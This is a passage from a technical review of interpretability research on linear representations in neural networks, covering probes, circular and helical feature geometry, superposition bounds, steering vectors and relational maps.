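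R² measures error relative to the spread of the values, so similar scores can correspond to very different errors in years. The songs, films and books all date from 1950 to 2020, so the standard deviation of their dates can't exceed 35 years. At an R² of 0.885, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 12 years. The historical figures died over a period of up to 3,000 years, and the dataset has no more than 350 of them per decade, so their deaths must span more than a thousand years. At an R² of 0.835, the error is over a century.

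Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own work. A model might have a separate feature for each country and no representation of latitude. The regression could then weight each country's feature by that country's latitude, placing every town at the centre of its country. The map would come from the labels used to train the regression, with only each town's country coming from the model.

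To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries, states, centuries or decades out of the training data. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predictions fell closer to its true location or date than its own prediction did. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly mattered (0.115 against 0.119). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They consider the evidence for this weak, because features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result. Even if they are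 right, there is better evidence for the relative positions of places than for equal distances on the map giving equal steps in the readout.

### Reading functions of a value

A regression on latitude assumes that latitude is the right thing to look for. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, dropped this assumption and reused the data on American places and on songs, films and books. The method searches for a function f of the value together with the probe that reads it, by minimising

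average of (f(z) − w·h − b)²

plus penalties that keep f smooth and w short. It also requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win every time. Once it has the best function, it looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

For release dates in Llama 2 7B, the most readable function was almost exactly the date itself. For places, the most readable function had a higher held-out R² than either latitude or longitude, and many others were readable too. Modell then combined these functions into new ones, each close to zero over most of its range. Many of the new functions for places peaked on a single state, and those for time separated the decades, though with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44 per function. The state a place is in can therefore be partly read from the same hidden states as its latitude, as we would expect from the objection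 about countries. A high R² for latitude shows that latitude can be read from the hidden states, but not that it is the quantity the model represents.

There is a general reason why one hidden state can offer several functions of the same value. Suppose that as z changes, its contribution to the hidden state traces a curve

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + uₖfₖ(z)

where the vectors u₁ to uₖ are linearly independent. A linear readout of the curve can only produce weighted sums of the functions f₁ to fₖ, plus a constant, and every such sum is available. If the curve is a straight line with evenly spaced values, the readout gives z and its rescalings. A curve that bends through more dimensions offers more functions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that networks arrange their representations to get the most out of the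 linear operations in the next layer. On this account z itself may or may not be among the readable functions. On a circle it is not.

### Seven days on a circle

If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A run can start on any of the seven days and have any of six lengths, which gives 42 labellings. Adding the two that put all the days in one class gives 44 out of 128, which matches Cover's count.

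The best linear prediction of the day's number from the two coordinates is

ẑ = 3 − sin(π(2k + 1)/7) / sin(π/7)

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

The squared errors add up to 9.4, against 28 for guessing 3 every time, so R² is about 0.66. The errors are systematic rather than random. Monday is decoded as later than Tuesday and Wednesday, and Sunday as earlier than Friday and Saturday, because a linear readout must return to its starting value after a full turn of the circle. Starting the week on another day would change which days are out of order but not R². The rank correlation of 0.79 makes the fit look better than it is.

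The day's number looks even more linear when tested for separability. Every question of the form "is this day earlier than Thursday?" splits the week into two runs of days, which a line can separate without error. But these lines point in different directions, and linear decoding of the day's number would require them to be parallel. The sine and cosine of the day's angle are linearly decodable exactly, since they are the two coordinates. An arctangent can then recover the day's number from them, but that step is nonlinear.

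All this applies to a plane, but a full hidden state has thousands of dimensions. If the average hidden states for the seven days differ in enough of them, some linear formula assigns the numbers 0 to 6 perfectly. Testing on new sentences would not expose the problem, because they mention the same seven days. One would have to leave out a day when fitting the formula, as Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries, and that leaves only six days to fit it to.

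### What models do with the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without looking for days in particular. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions. Two other groups gave similar circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

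Two unrelated one-dimensional features together fill a plane, so a two-dimensional picture isn't enough to show a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers scored how close each group came. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th by irreducibility.

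Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They fitted a linear probe from the hidden state at "Monday" to the sine and cosine of the day's angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set these two coordinates to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with the one from a prompt about Thursday. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

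The edits show that later layers use the circle to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. They don't show how the model adds two days to it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August half a turn around a circle. When they transplanted the part of the hidden state that carries the result into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. At the last token of the prompt, the month circle appeared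 reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum in layer 18.

Researchers also disagree about whether the arcs between the days represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that clock times move the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push at right angles to the circle's plane, along the direction in which early and late hours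 differ, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved a weekday's hidden state around the circle at constant speed in layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") moved the hidden state towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc. The researchers conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, which they compare to spokes. They note that weekdays may be especially likely to give this result because there are only seven, and that colours could behave differently.

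### Numbers on a helix

For whole numbers, models appear to combine a line with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state at a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix with nine columns, one for each function in the brackets. With a single T this curve is an ordinary helix, which rises steadily while it goes round. The circle with T = 10 depends only on the last digit, and the one with T = 2 only on whether the number is even.

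The value a can be decoded linearly from a helix but not from a circle, because a is one of the helix's coordinates. But a linear readout may not be precise enough for exact arithmetic. Whole numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so a readout with an R² of 0.99 would still have a root-mean-square error of about 3. It could confuse 47 with 49, while the circle for the last digit places 7 and 9 well apart.

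Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by intervention. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with a fitted version of the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from transplanting the whole hidden state:

| Task | Nine main axes of variation | Helix | Circles without the line | Polynomial |
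|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74 | 86 | 82 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 83 | 95 | 88 | 39 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 96 | 83 | 78 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 85 | 66 | 62 | 62 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the whole hidden state, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not. Removing the line from the helix reduced the effect only slightly. The polynomial, a smooth curve that includes the line, did less than half as well as the helix. A regression probe for the number a would have shown a good linear fit in this model but missed the parts of the representation that matter most for addition. On division and multiplication, the helix did worse than the nine axes along which the hidden states vary most, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the formula omits.

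The helix also fits what Feucht and colleagues found. They trained linear probes for sines and cosines only on ordinary addition and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Edits using the same probes could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but had to be ten times the natural size.

### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that, unlike circles and helices, does not reserve particular directions for a feature. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single hidden state. The task was to repeat up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, in order. Networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions all repeated 95 to 100 per cent of sequences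 correctly.

In the smallest networks, a token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and the length of its vector indicates its position. The hidden state is roughly

h = s₁E(x₁) + s₂E(x₂) + s₃E(x₃) + …

where E(x) is the vector for token x and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ shrink quickly. Decimal notation works in a similar way. The number 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 on a single axis at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. No linear function of the number gives its second digit, which climbs from 0 to 9 and starts again each time the first digit changes. To read it, one has to identify the 3 and subtract it. The GRU does much the same: it outputs the token with the largest scale, receives that token back as input, and removes it from the hidden state, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

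They tested three accounts of how a network stores its tokens by trying to swap one token for another. Under the first, each position has its own linear subspace. Under the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. The onion account adds the difference between the two token vectors, E(new) − E(old), at a scale learned for that position. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly, in per cent:

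| Dimensions of the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the onion edit works on the two smallest network sizes. Linear probes also failed to read the sequence from the 64-dimensional networks, as did nonlinear probes that read all positions at once. A probe that peeled off one token at a time was almost always right. The onion edit also works on large networks, whose positions have their own subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. For the small networks, the evidence also includes the failure of the alternatives.

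The onion is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything linearly, but how much it bears on language models is uncertain. The code suits a task in which the network retrieves items in a fixed order, and it is no longer the only solution once the hidden state is large enough. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, though they point out that a large language model also has to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions.

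### If a circle counts as linear

The preprint by Engels and colleagues originally had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They added "One-Dimensionally" after a debate in which Olah and others distinguished features that are nonlinear from features that have several dimensions. A footnote in the later version accepts that the circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a linear subspace of few dimensions. Engels and colleagues write the hidden state as

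h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each feature fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. Features still combine by addition, which was the part of the hypothesis that Olah considered deeper. Onion codes remain a problem for it, because lengthening a token's vector moves the token to another position in the sequence and does not make it stronger.

Counting circular representations as linear gives up much of what linear decoding claimed, including the meaning of a vector's length. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that code for the presence of something from features that code for a value. A longer vector for "this text is in French" can mean stronger evidence of French. But if a coordinate stores the cosine of an angle, doubling it from 0.5 to 1 gives a different angle, and doubling it again gives 2, which is not the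 cosine of any real angle. The paper describes value-coding features as a possible exception to linearity in the mathematical sense.

The claim also becomes harder to refute. Any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most six dimensions, so "the days lie in a linear subspace" rules out nothing unless it limits the number of dimensions. Someone who fails to decode the day's number can also try its sine, and then some other function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that some nonlinear codes can be described as linear ones with "more exotic features". In the discussion under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith remarks that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and that such rescues are common. Modell's method partly addresses this problem by limiting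 how complicated the functions may be and scoring each one on held-out data.

Some researchers prefer to explain the circles using one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that each have a single direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reconstructs the circle of dates from the activations of twelve month-related features in a sparse autoencoder. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found fit this explanation well. "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be separate features with overlapping directions, and a shorter vector would mean less confidence in the day. The weekday circle would then support only claims about whether each of the seven days is present, not claims about decoding a value. This explanation is less convincing for numbers, because GPT-J's addition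 depends on the sines and cosines themselves.

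## Is a feature stored along the direction that reads it?

In general it is not. A successful linear probe shows that some vector reads a feature's value from the hidden state. It doesn't show which vector the model adds to the hidden state when the feature is present, and the two can point in very different directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear storage, which they call linear representation, means that the hidden state is a weighted sum

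h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear access means that linear decoding works for all m features at once, so each has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within ε of zᵢ. Storage is the additive claim that Olah considered the deeper one. *Toy Models of Superposition* had argued that linear storage makes features "linearly accessible" to the next layer, and many researchers have treated the two claims as one.

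### Cats and happiness in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and stores two features. Text about cats adds a multiple of a_cat = (1, 0), and happy text adds a multiple of a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness of 1 has the hidden state

h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Taking the dot product with a_cat gives 2.6, which is too high by 0.6, because the happy vector leans towards the cat vector. The exact probe vectors are

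b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25)

These vectors give b_cat·h = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and b_happy·h = 1. They recover the amount of each feature from any mixture of the two because b_cat is perpendicular to a_happy, b_happy is perpendicular to a_cat, and each has a dot product of 1 with its own representation vector. Because b_cat must be perpendicular to a_happy, it points 37 degrees away from a_cat.

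The difference matters for steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change what the model does. A vector that reads a feature well can be a poor steering vector because adding it can also change the readings of other features. Adding a_cat raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding b_cat raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by 0.94, since b_happy·b_cat = 1.25 × (−0.75). Scaled down to raise the cat reading by exactly 1, b_cat still lowers the happy reading by 0.6.

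With more dimensions the two kinds of vector can differ much more. Garg and colleagues take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁ to cₘ, p and q, and construct

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

Each bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and each bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0, so the probe vectors read the features almost perfectly. But with λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A cosine this low requires long vectors, here about 3.2 units each. If all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

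The construction is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which have one set of weights for reading features and another for rebuilding the hidden state. Researchers have disagreed about which set contains a feature's "true" direction. On this account, each feature has both a reading vector and a rebuilding vector, and neither is more genuine than the other.

### Storage without access, and access without storage

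Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example of features that are stored but not linearly accessible. A model stores two independent yes-or-no features in a single dimension, as h = z₁ − z₂. No linear formula can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. But a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers z₁ from h except when both features are present. If each feature occurs in 1 per cent of texts, the R² of this recovery is 0.99. If the features instead never occur together, h exceeds 0.5 exactly when the first feature is present, so that feature is linearly separable but not linearly decodable.

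Sometimes no decoder can recover which features are active. Suppose three features are stored along unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. These vectors sum to zero, so a text in which all three features are equally active has the same hidden state as a text with none of them.

Conversely, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes representations that are not a sum of one part per concept, even though linear probes classify every concept perfectly. This can happen when the hidden state is h = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂). The first two coordinates give the features exactly, but the third appears only when both features are present, so the state for the pair is not the sum of the two separate states. Counting the product as a third feature would restore additivity, but it would mean accepting the "exotic features"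 discussed earlier.

Probes therefore can't test how a feature is stored, but adding representation vectors can. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the vectors for the two separate pictures was similar to the vector for the combined picture. Across ten further examples, the similarity was well above a baseline in the model's representations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). They measured cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the result is stronger evidence about the sum's direction than about its length.

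### How many features fit

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. It can work if few features are active in any one text. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions.

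If the decoder may be nonlinear, compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, supplies the answer. One method, basis pursuit, considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed hidden state and picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable representation vectors, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly when d is of the order of

k log(m/k)

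Random vectors are suitable with high probability. The method works only if all the representation vectors are known, and it solves a new optimisation problem for each hidden state.

Fixed probe vectors need more room. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every combination within a tolerance ε requires d to be at least of the order of

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

and that k² log m is enough. The number of features can grow exponentially with d in both cases, so the price of linear access lies mainly in how many can be active together.

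Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and a typical hidden state has 4,096. These figures set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so they illustrate growth rates but don't show whether a particular model has enough dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove their main lower bound only for an error tolerance ε above k^(3/2)·√5/√m, which is 2.24 here. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, so estimating every feature as zero would already meet that tolerance. Their version for yes-or-no features requires only that k be less than √m, which holds here, but it doesn't specify the constant either.

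The k² comes from interference. For a stored sum, the reading of feature i is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

and everything after the first term is error contributed by other active features. In the worst case all k errors have the same sign, so each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ has to stay below about ε/k. Random vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. Bringing that down to ε/k takes d of the order of k²/ε², and keeping all pairs among m features below the limit adds the factor log m. Basis pursuit avoids the k² because it works out which features are active and takes their overlaps into account.

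A cleverer arrangement of vectors can't avoid this bound either. The m × m matrix of overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most d, because the vectors have d coordinates. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a network must have, then implies that some feature has such interference from at least 2k others, at least k of them with the same sign. A text in which exactly k of these same-sign features are active moves the reading by more than ε, although the feature being read is absent. The argument doesn't assume that aᵢ equals bᵢ, so using separate probe vectors doesn't remove the bound. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't either.

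Such unlucky combinations may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one combination of k features, chosen without regard to their representation vectors, which are random. The errors then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum is about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Without noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

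where δ is the chance that any of the m readings is off by ε or more. Linear access to a typical combination thus needs only about k log m dimensions. For a million features with 20 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination would need about 103,000 at the same tolerance. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active, Vompa found that a closely related estimate matched the actual failure rate well when failures were rare.

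However, trained models do not necessarily place their features in random directions. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions. The overlap helps a probe when the two occur together, as they usually do, but pushes it toward the wrong answer for "Christmas in July".

### When a probe meets a new combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this kind of failure. Adding a third and a fourth feature, rain and sadness, to the example above shows how it happens. Cats stay at (1, 0), rain adds a multiple of (0, 1), and sadness adds a multiple of (−0.6, −0.8). Values run from 0 to 1. Each training text contains either cats and rain or rain and sadness, so cats and sadness never occur together. The probe has to tell whether the cat value exceeds 0.5.

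In the texts with cats and rain, the first coordinate equals the cat value. In the texts with rain and sadness, it is never positive. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 is therefore right every time on both kinds of text. But a text about a very sad cat, with a cat value of 0.9 and a sadness of 1, has the hidden state (0.3, −0.8), so the probe misses the cat. The vector (1, −0.75) would correctly read 0.9 here, but it fails on texts with cats and rain. The correct boundary bends where the active pair of features changes, so no single line is right for all the pairs. A decoder that first identifies which two features are active can still recover both values.

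Simulations with 50 to 10,000 features confirmed the effect. A nonlinear method given the true representation vectors was about 97 per cent accurate on combinations missing from the training data, however many features there were. With up to 500 features, a version that had to learn the vectors reached 92 per cent, against 83 for a linear probe. With many more features, this version no longer learned the vectors well and was less accurate than the probe. The main obstacle to better decoding is therefore finding the representation vectors.

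The evidence from language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification datasets with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear method averaged 95.8 per cent and linear probes 95.6. These datasets don't withhold combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural language that does. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) approaches the question by using interference between feature directions to rank combinations of concepts by how likely a language model is to fail on them.

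### Three notions and the inner product that links them

Reading and steering vectors also separate in the last layer of a language model, where the unembedding makes the relation between them exact. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three notions of a linear concept there:

- Subspace: the difference between the unembedding rows for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference for "woman" and "man", and likewise for all such pairs.
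- Measurement: a linear probe on the hidden state gives the log-odds of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The subspace notion leads to measurement in one step. Dividing two softmax probabilities cancels their common denominator, so

log(p(queen)/p(king)) = (u_queen − u_king)·h

If the differences for all pairs are positive multiples of one vector g, then g·h reads the concept for every pair, up to a scale that may vary between pairs. So g is a probe vector, obtained without training a probe. Unlike a trained probe, it doesn't pick up other properties that coincide with the concept in the training data, such as gender if most French text were about men.

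Intervening on a concept requires a different vector v. It must have a positive dot product with that concept's g and a dot product of zero with the g of every causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. In two dimensions, a_cat was the right vector to add because it met the same condition.

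To get from g to v, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy

where M is a matrix that makes the g vectors of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Given enough such concepts, v = Mg. In the example of cats and happiness,

M = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

with the semicolon separating the rows. It turns the probe vector (1, −0.75) into the representation vector (1, 0), and (0, 1.25) into (0.6, 0.8). The two probe vectors have an ordinary dot product of −0.94 and a causal inner product of zero.

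For a real model, M is unknown. Park and colleagues assume that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on any causally separable concept. This assumption leaves d numbers undetermined. They set them all to 1, without a principled reason for that choice, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. For all but one ("thing" to "part"), the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. A direction computed only from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. Adding the intervention vector for gender to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen"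 more likely than "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

### Orthogonality by chance

Most pairs of concepts were also close to orthogonal under the estimated inner product, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that almost any vectors would pass this test. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. Using the estimated M also amounts to rescaling the space until the unembedding rows vary equally in every direction, which tends to make them more nearly orthogonal.

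They repeated experiments from a later paper by Park's group on categories and hierarchies in Gemma 2B. The representations of joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one would expect them to be opposites. Categories filled with unrelated objects were also nearly orthogonal, and the pattern persisted when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding.

The later paper also found that the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Lee and colleagues consider a comparison with random vectors uninformative here. If a random vector r replaces "animal", the inner product of r with the step from r to "mammal" is about −‖r‖², which is nonzero simply because r has nonzero length.

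Orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that the estimated inner product matches the model's concepts. The objection doesn't affect the link between unembedding differences and log-odds, which follows from algebra. It also doesn't explain why paired words share a direction, since Park and colleagues compared them with 100,000 random pairs.

### What changes with the coordinates

Training can't determine the right inner product in the last layer. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden state by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ changes the angles between the g vectors but leaves all the scores u·h, and therefore all the probabilities, the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) builds a general argument on this kind of freedom.

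Suppose a change of coordinates turns each hidden state h into Ah + t. A displacement v, such as a representation or steering vector, becomes Av. A probe vector w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, because only then does it give the same readings, apart from a constant. If A doubles every coordinate, displacements become twice as long and probe vectors half as long. The table shows what happens to cats and happiness when A doubles only the second coordinate:

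| | Original coordinates | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| a_cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a_happy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.6) |
| b_cat | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.375) |
| b_happy | (0, 1.25) | (0, 0.625) |
| Effect of adding a_cat on the happy reading | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of adding b_cat on the happy reading | −0.94 | −0.23 |

The probe vectors read the same values as before, and steering with a_cat still has no side effect. But the side effect of steering with b_cat is now a quarter of what it was, so its size depends on the coordinates as well as on the features.

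Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probe vectors into displacements is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns them all into zero. An inner product gives a rule that is consistent only under changes that preserve lengths and angles. If only the direction of the displacement matters, uniform scaling is harmless too. Researchers can therefore compare a probe vector and a steering vector by cosine once they have chosen an inner product. Adding the probe's coefficients to a hidden state, as some steering studies do, also requires a fixed scale. Fitting a probe can involve a choice of inner product too, because with the usual penalty on the length of w, stretching the axes generally leads to a different probe.

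Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, because training produces one particular set of weights. They add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from them has to show that the angles recur across training runs.

Another option is to derive the geometry from the model's predictions, which stay the same when the coordinates change. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, do this for hidden states that feed a softmax. Their method, dual steering, uses a linear probe to change one concept, and they prove that it changes the others as little as possible.

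## How is an affine map for a relation extracted from a model?

The usual method computes the map from the model's derivatives. Hernandez and colleagues run a language model on a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" and compute how the final hidden state responds to tiny changes in the vector at "Davis". Those rates of change form the matrix W, and subtracting W times the "Davis" vector from the final hidden state gives the constant b. The method requires no training and only about eight examples of a relation. But derivatives describe a nonlinear function only near the points where they are computed, so the map may fail for other subjects. Researchers therefore test it on subjects they did not use to build it.

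### Matrices, offsets and both together

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) wanted a program to complete facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer" from other facts about the same family. They gave each person a vector and each relation a square matrix. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt" should give a vector close to Jennifer's.

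Their simplest example is arithmetic with the digits 0 to 9, in which 9 + 3 wraps around to 2. One can place the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and let the matrix for "+3" rotate every vector by 108 degrees. This moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, the program had found an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90.

The program learned the vectors and matrices together. Minimising the distance between the product Ra and the right answer b would not have worked, because shrinking every vector to zero makes that distance zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised the sum, over all known facts, of

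log( exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²) )

where v runs over all the concepts. This rewards a product that is closer to the right answer than to the others. (Facts with several right answers get less weight each.) On 112 facts about two families, with vectors of only three dimensions, the program got all 12 facts right that were missing from its training data. It could name both of Colin's aunts even when training had left out every statement about who they were.

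Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a single offset between word vectors characterises each relation, which is why adding and subtracting the vectors can solve analogies. This gives a simpler map, o ≈ s + b, in which the matrix is the identity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, reported something similar inside language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. For tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses, a key step was adding a vector, which an MLP typically did.

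A translation moves all points by the same amount, so the vectors for two guitarists stay the same distance apart. A matrix can bring them closer together, which suits a relation that maps many subjects to a few objects. Hernandez and colleagues allow both a matrix and a translation. Paccanaro and Hinton chose their vectors to make the relations linear, whereas Hernandez and colleagues study hidden states that a language model learned by predicting text. That task does not require a relation between hidden states to be affine.

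### From a prompt to a matrix

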